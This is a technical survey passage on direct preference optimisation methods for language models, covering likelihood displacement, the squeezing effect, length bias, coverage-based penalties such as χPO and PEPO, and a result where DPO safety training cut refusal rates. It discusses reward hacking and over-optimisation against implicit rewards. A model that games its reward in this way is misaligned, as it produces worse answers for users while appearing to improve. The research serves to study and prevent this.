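DPO and IPO constrain only the margin, so training can make the preferred answer less likely than it was at the start, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as occurring when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred answers in the dataset.

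Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.4, the rejected one 0.4 and all other answers together 0.2. After training, these are 0.2, 0.02 and 0.78. The log-ratios are log(0.5), or −0.69, and log(0.05), or −3.00, so h is 2.30. At β = 1 the DPO loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.10, although the policy now produces the preferred answer half as often. With β near 0.22, the IPO target equals this margin, so the IPO loss is zero. Both losses would be the same for a policy with probabilities of 0.80, 0.08 and 0.12. Contextual preference accuracy would also be the same for both policies, and Wills and colleagues warn that it can be high while both answers lose probability.

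### What it takes for the preferred answer to fall

Gradient descent does not pick among these policies at random. Give every answer its own free score s, and let the policy's probabilities be proportional to exp(s). For a single pair, the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Each step therefore raises the preferred answer's score by some amount a, lowers the rejected answer's by a, and leaves the rest alone. The preferred answer's new probability is

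π⁺eᵃ / ( π⁺eᵃ + π⁻e⁻ᵃ + rest )

where π⁺, π⁻ and the rest are the old probabilities. They sum to 1, so the denominator is smaller than eᵃ and the probability has to rise. From 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, training to h = 2.30 ends at 0.79, 0.08 and 0.13.

This guarantee no longer holds when a prompt has several pairs. If A beat B in one record and C beat D in ten, and C was already likely, training on the ten records can raise C's probability at the expense of A's, even though A never lost a comparison.

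In a language model, the answers also share parameters. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) considers the simplest case, where an answer's log-ratio is a weighted sum of fixed features, minus a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. A DPO step then shifts the weights along the difference between the two answers' features. An answer whose features lie further in that direction gains more than the preferred answer does. For example, suppose there is a single feature, with a value of 0 for the rejected answer, 1 for the preferred one and 1.9 for everything else. Training to h = 2.30 then gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.2, the rejected one 0.02 and everything else 0.78, which is the bad outcome from above. The preferred answer's probability first rises to 0.42 and then declines, while the loss falls throughout.

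For a general network, let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the parameters. A small DPO step moves the parameters along g⁺ − g⁻, so to a first approximation

- log π(y⁺ | x) changes in proportion to |g⁺|² − g⁺·g⁻
- log π(y⁻ | x) changes in proportion to g⁺·g⁻ − |g⁻|²

*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this coupling gradient entanglement. The margin changes by |g⁺ − g⁻|², so it never shrinks, but the preferred answer loses probability whenever g⁺·g⁻ is larger than |g⁺|². This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient to be longer. If the lengths of g⁺ and g⁻ are 1 and 2 and the cosine between them is 0.8, the preferred log-probability changes by −0.6 and the rejected one by −2.4 per unit of step.

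### Pairs that are too similar

Most explanations for why the preferred answer loses probability start from similarity, because similar answers tend to have similar gradients. Razin and colleagues report that Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the cause is a low edit distance, meaning that few token changes would turn one answer into the other. One reason to expect this is that if two answers begin with the same ten tokens, the log-probabilities of those tokens cancel in the margin. Lowering each of them by 0.1 lowers the log-probability of both answers by 1 and leaves the loss unchanged.

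Razin and colleagues showed that displacement can occur even with one-token answers and a single training prompt. They used statements from the Persona dataset, to which a model replies with one token saying whether it agrees. After one pass of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single random prompt, and repeated this for ten prompts per setting. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while that of "Yes" rose. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and the tokens that gained probability included "Maybe", "No" and "Never". Results were similar with IPO, and with models that had skipped the supervised fine-tuning.

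Their explanation applies the feature argument to the network's last layer, which holds one vector per token and scores each token by the inner product of its vector with the model's internal state. When training acts on the internal state, each token gains according to how well its vector aligns with the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. For example, if "Never" is at 0, "No" at 1 and "Yes" at 1.9 on a scale from denial to assent, the step from "Never" to "No" points toward "Yes".

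For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a score of similarity. Let H⁺ be the sum of the model's internal states over the positions of the preferred answer, and H⁻ the same for the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

H⁺·H⁻ − |H⁺|²

which has the same form as the condition on the gradients. The derivation treats the internal states as freely trainable, describes only the instantaneous change, and sets to one a set of coefficients that the researchers found to be mostly positive in practice.

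The CHES score was tested on UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm with three models. Each model was trained separately on five groups of 512 records, ranging from the lowest CHES scores to the highest. On UltraFeedback, the higher a group's score, the more log-probability its preferred answers lost, while preferred answers in the low-scoring groups gained log-probability. Groups chosen by edit distance showed no such pattern, and their preferred answers mostly gained log-probability. This is evidence against edit distance as a general explanation. It is weaker evidence about datasets built by changing a few tokens of a correct answer, since *DPO-Shift* (2025) notes that the answers in UltraFeedback come from different models.

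Length may explain part of the success of CHES. Over 99% of the inner products between internal states were positive for Llama 3 8B, so a long rejected answer adds many positive terms to the score, and high-scoring records often had longer rejected answers. Razin and colleagues therefore used a length-normalised score to filter data.

### Refusals that turned into compliance

The most worrying result concerns safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. If both answers or neither were refusals, a reward model chose the preferred one.

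After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B IT. It dropped by similar amounts on held-out prompts. In more than 70% of the records both answers were refusals, so training mostly lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another, much like "Never" and "No". Breaking the ties at random gave similar results, which suggests that the drop didn't happen because the reward model scored weaker refusals higher. Training only on pairs of refusals also lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs of non-refusals.

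These models are fairly small, and the data contained an unusual share of near-duplicates. But the setting is a natural one, because two answers sampled from a model that already behaves well will often both be good.

### Where the probability goes

The lost probability must go to other answers, and Ren and Sutherland (2024) argue in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that much of it goes to whatever was already most likely under the model. They call this the squeezing effect, and it follows from how a network turns scores into probabilities. A gradient step that lowers the log-probability of one token raises every other token's score in proportion to its own current probability. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.80, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, and a step of size 1 pushes down the last one. The new probabilities are 0.89, 0.09, 0.02 and 0.002. The top token gained 0.09, of which less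 than 0.01 came from the rejected token and the rest came from the middle two, which the step did not target.

If both answers are single tokens after the same prompt, this side effect cancels, because the update that raises the preferred token contains the same terms with the opposite sign. Longer answers diverge, so their later tokens have different contexts. The terms for those tokens don't cancel, and the side effect can reach the preferred answer through the shared parameters.

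Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 records from HH or UltraFeedback. They tracked the log-probabilities of the recorded answers, paraphrases and unrelated text. During DPO, none of the answers they tracked became more likely. They also took the most probable next token at each position of the preferred answer and added up the log-probabilities. This sum rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes over the data. Each of these tokens is predicted from the preceding words of the preferred answer, so together they don't form a text that the model would write. The rise shows that the policy became more certain of its first choice at each position. They suggest that this certainty explains why models sometimes repeat themselves after preference training.

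The decline was worse when supervised fine-tuning had gone on for longer. The gradient condition helps explain this, since fine-tuning on the preferred answers makes them likely and so shortens g⁺. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), the preferred answer's decline starts late because the squeezing effect is strongest when the rejected answer is already improbable, and DPO keeps making it less probable.

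### What later work adds and disputes

*DPO-Shift* found that both preferred and rejected answers also became much less likely on test data, so displacement isn't limited to training examples. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes the same patterns as Ren and Sutherland, including especially severe suppression of outputs that were already unlikely.

*MaPPO* (2025) reports a stronger claim, attributed to later work by Rafailov and others, that DPO inevitably lowers the likelihood of the preferred answer. The argument is that the average log-ratio over answers drawn from the reference policy equals minus KL(π_ref, π), which can't be positive. However, this average covers everything the reference policy writes, including the rejected answers. In the free-score example it is −0.46, although the preferred answer's probability nearly doubles. The conclusion follows only if the preferred answers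 are typical draws from the reference policy, which is roughly the case after supervised fine-tuning on those same answers.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, attributes the squeezing effect to "easy" rejected answers rather than to preference optimisation itself. The policy already assigns these answers a low probability. DPO gives pairs containing them a small weight, but often not small enough to remove their gradient.

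Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, locate the problem in the KL penalty. They consider penalties of the form

Σ_y π_ref(y | x) f( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

where f(t) = t log t gives the usual KL divergence. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from an objective whose penalty covers only the recorded answers. The function t log t is lowest at t = 1/e, so this incomplete penalty favours policies that keep each recorded answer at 37% of its reference probability. If some unrecorded answer has a reward at least as high, the optimal policy never gives a recorded answer more than that. The DPO loss has many minimisers, so the theorem doesn't predict that training will end at this one. It shows that the loss can't distinguish the objective a developer wants from one that rewards displacement.

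One remedy is to use a function f whose minimum is at t = 1 or above. SquaredPO uses f(t) = ½(log t)², so its loss has (log t)/t in place of each log-ratio, log t. To test it, researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on summaries of Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared the trained model's summaries with the starting model's.

| Passes over the data | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
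| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

Under DPO, 99.6% of the preferred answers that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in each of the next three. Under SquaredPO the share was 4.2%. Pipano and colleagues attribute the difference to the new loss pushing an answer back harder the further it has fallen. SquaredPO probably also benefits from stopping earlier on each record, which may explain much of its advantage. They ran both losses with settings that are standard for DPO, such as β = 0.01. At that value, once a rejected answer has fallen to 1% of its reference probability and the preferred one hasn't moved, the record's weight is about 0.01 under SquaredPO and still 0.49 under DPO. A larger β might also make DPO stop earlier. Neither loss clearly improved on the starting model, so the experiment mainly compares how well they avoid damaging it. Pipano and colleagues state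 that their condition on f is necessary for preventing displacement, but that they have not proved it sufficient.

### Remedies, by what they do to the gradient

The table compares the remedies on the record whose gradients have lengths 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.8 between them. It gives the change in each log-probability per unit of step, with any added term as strong as the DPO term.

| Remedy | Direction of the step | Preferred | Rejected |
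|---|---|---|---|
| None | g⁺ − g⁻ | −0.6 | −2.4 |
| Likelihood term | 2g⁺ − g⁻ | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| Penalty, preferred answer above its reference probability | g⁺ − g⁻ | −0.6 | −2.4 |
| Penalty, preferred answer below it | 2g⁺ − g⁻ | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| Half the push on the rejected answer | g⁺ − ½g⁻ | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| Removing the record | none | 0 | 0 |

A likelihood term adds −λ log π(y⁺ | x) to the loss. The idea is as old as DPO. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists two early methods that combine a ranking loss with such a term, SLiC-HF and RRHF, and ORPO's likelihood term serves the same purpose. On this record, the term by itself would raise the rejected answer's log-probability by 1.6 and the preferred one's by only 1, so it slows the growth of the margin from 1.8 to 1.2. The same trade-off occurs on every pair that suffers from displacement,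 because displacement happens exactly when g⁺·g⁻ exceeds |g⁺|², which is also when the term raises the rejected answer more than the preferred one. The term also keeps raising the preferred answer's probability after DPO's weight has faded, and from then on training amounts to imitating the recorded preferred answers.

A penalty can avoid this by acting only when needed. One form adds

λ max( 0, log π_ref(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁺ | x) )

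which is zero until the preferred answer falls below its reference probability and then pushes up with constant strength. Pipano and colleagues name Pal and colleagues among those who have added a penalty against displacement, and object that λ is one more setting to tune. A penalty on y⁺ also doesn't control where the rejected answer's probability goes. In the opening example, a policy with probabilities of 0.40, 0.04 and 0.56 has the same margin of 2.30 and incurs no penalty, although the unrated answers have almost tripled their share.

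Halving the push on the rejected answer gives a step in the same direction as the likelihood term, but half as long. *MaPPO* belongs to this group because it uses prior knowledge to weaken the push. Ren and Sutherland instead fine-tune on both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected answers are no longer improbable when DPO starts to push them down. Before DPO, this model won 47% of comparisons with a normally trained one. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% according to ChatGPT and 60% according to Claude. After six passes, it won 67% and 54%, respectively.

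Filtering doesn't change the loss. It removes the records in which the gradients are most entangled. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept the 5% of records with the lowest CHES scores. Refusal rates then rose more than with a likelihood term, which had prevented the drop. Keeping up to 15% of the records worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. Discarding at least 85% of a dataset wastes a lot of data, and the researchers haven't tested whether filtering helps with general instruction following. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still cites similar pairs as the likely cause of displacement and filtering as potentially the better remedy.

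### When a fall does no harm

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer the single-token answer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained most were "yes" and versions of the word with a space in front. They infer from DPO's success in general instruction following that displacement is often harmless there. A long answer has many good paraphrases, and the policy would almost never have written the recorded text word for word.

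A fall in the preferred answer's probability can be optimal under the KL-penalised objective. Suppose the preferred answer has a true reward of 1, the rejected answer 0 and all other answers 3. With β = 1 and reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 respectively, the optimal policy assigns them 0.20, 0.07 and 0.73. The preferred answer loses half its probability because better answers exist. The preference pair contains no information about those better answers, so whether DPO moves probability toward them or toward worse ones depends on how the network generalises.

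The risk is greatest where few answers are acceptable, as with refusals or questions that have one correct reply. In these cases, a fall in the preferred answer's log-probability is a reason to read what the model now writes, because the log-probability can fall just as much when "Yes" becomes "yes" as when "No" becomes "Yes".

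## Reward hacking when the reward is implicit

DPO and IPO train no separate reward model, so it is less obvious what the policy could exploit. The usual evidence for reward hacking is a divergence between the reward being optimised and a separate measure of quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a fixed reward model in place of human judges, trained a second reward model on its labels, and tracked the first model's score while optimising against the second. DPO doesn't allow this comparison because every policy is already the KL-penalised optimum of its own implicit reward, so there is no separate optimised score to track.

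The recorded preferences are still an imperfect proxy for quality, and the implicit reward extends them to answers that nobody compared. A policy is over-optimised when its answers get worse while its loss keeps falling. Under the stricter definition in *Correlated Proxies*, reward hacking also requires the policy to end up worse than the one it started from. The DPO run by Pipano and colleagues that won only 34.7% of comparisons with its starting model would qualify, if GPT-4, which judged the comparisons, is reliable.

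### Quality against distance

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tests for reward hacking in DPO, IPO and the hinge loss (SLiC). The researchers fine-tuned Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using seven values of β for each loss and model size, for a total of 63 runs. GPT-4 then compared each policy's summaries of 256 held-out posts with those in the dataset. The models are small and old, but few later studies vary the loss, model size and β together.

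Under all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference policy increased. Most runs with a small β did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse while the divergence kept growing, so the decline doesn't require repeated passes over the data. The smallest model moved furthest from its reference policy and began to decline almost at once. With 256 posts, a single win rate has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the pattern across runs is more reliable than any one of them.

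The researchers fitted the win rates with a formula from the 2022 study of reward models,

R(d) = d (a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants. This curve peaks and then returns to its starting value at 2.7 times the d of the peak, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. It fitted with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d did about as well. The data therefore support a hump, not this particular formula.

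IPO generally ended at a lower KL divergence than DPO or SLiC for the same β, and the 6.9-billion-parameter IPO models showed little or no decline. These runs used the IPO loss (βh − 1)², whose target margin is twice the one in the IPO paper, so a stricter target can't explain the difference. The shape of the loss probably explains it, because its gradient is zero at βh = 1, whereas DPO still gives a record at that margin a weight of 0.27.

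However, a developer can also keep DPO close to the reference policy by raising β. Showing that IPO protects better against reward hacking would require evidence that models trained with it give better answers at the same KL divergence. An IPO run that never moves as far from the reference policy as the point where the other methods get worse doesn't show this.

For a given model size, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy in picking the preferred answer indicated which policy wrote better summaries. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with newer models: Zephyr 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, trained on UltraFeedback with DPO. For all three, the win rate against the starting model rose for the first few passes and then dropped considerably.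 Stopping at the lowest validation loss did not select the best version.

### Answers that grow longer

Excess length is the easiest flaw to measure. In Anthropic's HH data, the preferred answers average 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. In the Reddit summaries, the averages are 37.9 and 35.2. These gaps are only 5% and 8%, but in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found that a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO wrote answers averaging about twice the length of those in the data. Smaller values of β led to longer answers.

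Their remedy subtracts α times an answer's number of tokens from its reward in the KL-penalised objective. Repeating the DPO derivation with this term gives the loss

−log σ( βh + α(n⁺ − n⁻) )

where n⁺ and n⁻ are the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers. Suppose α is 0.01 and the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer. At the start of training, the record's weight is then 0.27 instead of 0.50. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter, its weight is 0.73. With an 80% preference for the longer answer, the optimal βh falls from 1.39 to 0.39. The penalty makes no distinction between a long answer that won because of its length and one that won because it contained more useful information.

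At the same β, the penalty shortened answers considerably and barely changed the win rate. When Park and colleagues compared runs with equal average length, penalised runs with a small β won almost 20% more often than unpenalised runs at β = 0.5 on the HH data, and almost 15% more often on the summaries. The penalised runs had also moved further from the reference policy, so part of the gain may come from learning more from the comparisons.

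These experiments also bear on the decline in dialogue runs that the DPO paper reported but left unexplained. On the same data, Park and colleagues found that standard DPO nearly doubled the length of answers and reached its best win rate within the first tenth of a pass. The penalised run kept improving for two passes and finished with a higher win rate, answers about half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. They suspect that DPO quickly learns to produce longer answers, which GPT-4 also tends to favour as a judge, and then fails to learn subtler features.

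They trace the problem to answers outside the training data. On the recorded answers, the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length. On answers that the policy wrote itself, length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in the implicit reward. Some of this correlation would occur without any length bias, because when the policy writes the answer, the average log-ratio of each new token is a KL divergence, which can't be negative. Longer answers therefore tend to have larger implicit rewards under any policy that has moved away from its reference. The growth in length is better evidence of exploitation than this correlation.

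A length penalty corrects only a flaw the developer has anticipated. When Rafailov and colleagues added one to their 2.8-billion-parameter runs, the policies still over-optimised, perhaps more severely. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), which also addresses only length, changes the likelihoods in the loss instead of adding a penalty, and reports outputs 10% to 40% shorter along with better performance.

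### What the comparisons leave open

The comparisons don't determine how much probability an uncompared answer gets, as the earlier examples with answer C showed. This is still true with IPO's finite target. Suppose β = 1, the reference policy is uniform, and A is always labeled as preferred to B. Probabilities of 0.62, 0.38 and 0 for A, B and C then meet the target almost exactly, and so do 0.062, 0.038 and 0.90.

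In a network with shared parameters, training could in principle avoid such solutions. Rafailov and colleagues tested this with a small recurrent network that chooses one of three actions at each of three steps, which let them track the probabilities of all 27 possible sequences. They first trained the network to imitate three sequences, then gave it a single comparison between two of them. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, at β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. Repeated DPO runs distributed that probability quite differently from one another. A single comparison is an extreme case of scarce data, but the experiment shows that IPO's finite target doesn't prevent this drift.

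They also suggest how an error about an unseen token could spread. In a policy trained with DPO, the value of a half-written answer is

β log( average of exp(value of continuation / β) )

with the average taken over the reference policy's continuations. Suppose the implicit reward values one continuation at 1 and all others at 0, and the reference policy chooses the first 1% of the time. The half-written answer is then worth 0.02 at β = 1, 0.54 at β = 0.1 and 0.95 at β = 0.01. If the value of 1 is an error about a continuation absent from the data, a small β passes most of it back to the earlier tokens. This is an interpretation of DPO, and the experiments don't isolate its effect.

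Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, ask whether the recorded data simply contain too little information, or whether DPO uses them badly. Their answer relies on a measure of coverage. If the recorded answers come from the reference policy, the coverage coefficient of a policy π is

C(π) = average over π's answers of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

C is 1 for the reference policy and 100 for a policy that always gives an answer with reference probability 0.01. A large C means the policy relies on answers that are rare in the data.

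C also limits a fitted reward's average error over π's answers. Let e(y) be the error for answer y and ε² the average of e² over the reference policy's answers. The average error over π's answers equals the average of e times π/π_ref over the reference policy's answers, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at most √(C(π) ε²). Suppose an answer with reference probability 0.001 has an error of 1 and all others have none. Then ε² is only 0.001, but a policy that always gives this answer has a C of 1,000 and an average error of 1.

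The KL divergence grows much more slowly than the coefficient C. For a policy that always gives one answer, the KL divergence is the logarithm of C, so a one-in-a-million answer has a coefficient of a million but a KL divergence of 13.8. A thousand records contain 2,000 answers, with about a 0.2% chance that this one is among them. The KL penalty therefore stays small even when the policy moves to answers about which the data contain almost no information.

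### A penalty that grows with missing coverage

Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, subtracts β times the χ² (chi-squared) divergence from the expected reward, in addition to the usual KL penalty. The χ² divergence is another measure of the distance between two distributions, and it equals C up to constants. They keep the KL term because, with the χ² term alone, the optimal policy could give some answers a probability of exactly zero, and the formula for recovering the reward from the policy would fail.

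For the combined penalty, with z = π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), the optimal policy satisfies

r(x, y) = β (z + log z) + a constant for each prompt

DPO has log z in place of z + log z. As before, the constant cancels between two answers to the same prompt, which leaves the loss

−log σ( β [ z⁺ + log z⁺ − z⁻ − log z⁻ ] )

Huang and colleagues also clip the quantity inside σ to a fixed range. The loss is flat outside that range, so unanimous labels no longer push the margin to infinity.

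The added z penalizes large increases in probability. Suppose an answer has reference probability 0.001, a fitted reward wrongly scores it 1 point higher than every other answer, and β is 0.1. The DPO optimum gives the answer a probability of 96%, while the χPO optimum gives it 0.9%. The penalty is the same if the answer really is better. To raise its probability to 50%, β must be about 0.14 for DPO and about 0.002 for χPO.

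In theory, with a suitable β, the trained policy's expected reward falls short of that of any other policy π\* by at most an amount proportional to √(C(π\*)/n), where n is the number of records. The trained policy is therefore competitive with every policy that the data cover well, even if they cover other policies badly. The corresponding bounds for DPO depend on the worst coverage among all the policies it could choose.

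An example from the paper shows how DPO and χPO differ on a dataset of 1,000 records. One answer, the safe one, has a reference probability of ½ and a true reward of ½. Two rare answers each have a reference probability of 1 in 2,000. One of them has a reward of 1 and the other 0, and the learner knows this but not which is which. All other answers have a reward of 0. In about one dataset in seven, neither rare answer appears, so the fit may well pick the wrong one. If it does, DPO at β = 0.05 gives that answer a probability of 96%, and the expected true reward is 0.02, compared with 0.25 for the reference policy. χPO gives the safe answer a probability of 99% and has an expected reward of 0.50.

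In this case, a larger β would prevent DPO's failure. At β = 0.15, DPO gives the safe answer a probability of 94%, and its expected reward is 0.47. Huang and colleagues construct a more elaborate case in which no β works. They also show that adding a likelihood term to DPO gives no comparable guarantee unless the set of possible policies has a convexity property that language models lack.

The guarantee requires strong assumptions: labels must follow the Bradley–Terry model, some setting of the network's parameters must produce the optimal policy, and the implicit rewards must be bounded. The bound also contains a factor of e²ᴿ, where R is the range of the true rewards. At R = 5 this factor is about 22,000, so the bound is too loose to help decide how many records to collect, though it does show which kind of coverage matters.

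They tested χPO on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and GPT-4o as the judge.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The best results of χPO and DPO are practically equal. χPO better tolerates a poor choice of β or too much training, although it also declined over four passes at β = 0.05. Comparing the methods at the same β overstates this advantage, because the same β restrains the policy more in χPO. Near the reference policy, a small change in log z changes z + log z by twice as much, so χPO starts out like DPO with β doubled, and the difference in restraint grows with z.

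Without the Bradley–Terry model, one can aim for a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. Huang and colleagues prove that good coverage of such a policy is not enough to learn one, because the data must also show how the possible rivals perform. They construct two sets of preferences for which every learning method fails on at least one, however many records it has. On average, some rival then beats the resulting policy at least 53% of the time. IPO on recorded data aims only for a high win rate against the sampling distribution, so this theorem doesn't apply to it directly.

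### When the recorded answers come from elsewhere

The guarantee for χPO also assumes that the recorded answers were sampled from the reference policy. Developers often break this condition. The answers in UltraFeedback come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, and someone fine-tuning a small open model on them can't compute the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to its answers. An answer may then be common in the data but rare under the reference policy, so χPO would restrain the policy where data are plentiful. An answer can also be rare in the data but common under the reference policy, in which case χPO would restrain the policy too little where data are scarce.

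Barla and colleagues propose PEPO for this situation. It splits the records into parts and trains a copy of the policy on each with a slightly modified DPO loss. The combined policy takes the lowest probability that any copy assigns to each answer, then rescales these probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose one copy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30, and another gives them 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. Ignoring a per-prompt correction, the combined policy gives them 0.85, 0.14 and 0.01. C nearly disappears because the copies disagree about it. PEPO resembles the pessimistic distillation of Fisch and colleagues, but it doesn't use explicit reward models.

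On UltraFeedback, PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off where DPO's fell. With each method at its best point in training, the win rates against the starting model were:

| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with a likelihood term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

Barla and colleagues attribute PEPO's lead to the other two methods losing their guarantees on these data. They may be right, but choosing the best point for each method removes most of the damage from over-optimisation, so the table can't show how well each method resists it. Combining several models may also help for unrelated reasons. The levelling-off during training is better evidence for their claim. They report that PEPO also performed well with the 34-billion-parameter model Yi.

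PEPO's guarantee covers only a finite table of prompts and answers, and its bound grows with the number of possible answers. A language model has far too many possible answers for the bound to be informative. In practice, the researchers also take the minimum token by token, because working with whole answers makes generation slow.

### Fresh comparisons

Another way to improve coverage is to collect comparisons of answers that the current policy writes. An answer that gains probability by mistake then soon appears in the data, where a reader can reject it. In the three-answer example, suppose people always prefer A to B and both to C, the previously unrated answer. A policy that has drifted to probabilities of 0.062, 0.038 and 0.90 for A, B and C will produce C in nearly every comparison, and C will lose whenever it is compared with A or B. Online IPO, the version that Calandriello and colleagues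 study, has its equilibrium at 0.45, 0.31 and 0.24 for β = 1 and a uniform reference policy.

However, fresh answers need new labels. If people can't supply enough of them, a trained preference or reward model has to, and the policy can exploit that model's errors, as in two-stage training. In the NVIDIA experiments of Sun and colleagues, fresh answers improved the results when the true judge scored them, but made the results much worse when a learnt reward model did. Sampling from the current policy can therefore do more harm than good if the labels are unreliable on its new answers.

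*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes work in which repeatedly retraining reward models on new human feedback slowed over-optimisation, but each round helped less than the one before.

Some developers train with DPO first and then continue with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a larger β in the DPO stage leads to more reward hacking in the second stage, even though it keeps the policy nearer to familiar answers. They trained Qwen3 14B with DPO at β values of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38, then optimised each policy against three small reward models and tested it on school maths problems. Their measure of reward hacking, which adds up the amounts by which the growth in reward exceeded the growth in accuracy, was 31, 43 and 146 respectively.

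This is weak evidence. Three results would fall in rising order by chance one time in six. The penalty in the reinforcement learning stage also increased with β, so the runs differed in more than their starting point. For most of the training, accuracy had grown more than reward by this measure, in one run by a factor of about three million. The likely cause is division by a starting accuracy of zero plus a tiny constant. Sahoo and colleagues explain their result by a loss of variety at high β, but the three DPO policies had almost the same entropy, which measures how varied their token choices are.

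### What IPO does and does not limit

Discussions of IPO often conflate the claims that it limits overfitting to labels, limits drift from the reference policy, and prevents the policy from exploiting flawed preferences. The evidence for each claim is very different.

The claim about overfitting is proven for unrestricted policies, but the benefit for language models is less clear. IPO scored below DPO in Chowdhury and colleagues' noisy-label test, although their measure favoured policies that moved further from the reference. At a small β, even a finite target can lead the policy to assign a wrong label a probability close to 1.

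Experiments suggest that IPO drifts less, but this is not guaranteed. Rafailov and colleagues found that IPO stayed closer to the reference policy at the same β, as Tang and colleagues had found for large β. Both results describe typical training outcomes for particular models and datasets. The squared error controls the margins of recorded pairs, but the case of three answers and the 27-sequence experiment show that a policy can satisfy it while moving most of its probability elsewhere. Barla and colleagues accordingly count losses with a finite minimum among the heuristics that can help in practice but have no proof against over-optimisation.

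The claim about flawed preferences has little support. IPO maximises the rate at which the labelled preferences favour the policy's answers, whatever the reasons behind the labels. Suppose two answers are equally good, but 60% of readers choose the longer one because it looks more thorough. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, IPO gives the longer answer a probability of 73% and DPO gives it 98%. IPO amplifies the bias less than DPO at this β, but at β = 0.01 it gives the longer answer a probability above 99.99%. When Fisch and colleagues trained models on deliberately length-biased data, both IPO and DPO did worse than distillation from a reward model in most settings. More labels from the same readers would only make the estimate of their 60% preference more precise.

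## Image, video and diffusion language models

Every loss described so far requires the log-probability of a complete answer. For a language model that writes one token at a time, this is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. Most image and video generators, and some newer language models, don't provide such a simple sum.

To train a diffusion model, developers add random noise to real images and have a network predict the noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, typically over 100 to 1,000 steps. Many sequences of steps can end in the same image, and the image's probability is the total over all of them. Nobody can compute that total exactly, or the log-ratio and margin h that depend on it.

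Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares denoising paths instead of finished images. According to *ColorFLUX* (2026), Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned image models on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of human choices between images, and the models then produced images that matched the prompts better and had higher aesthetic scores.

### From a whole path to one step

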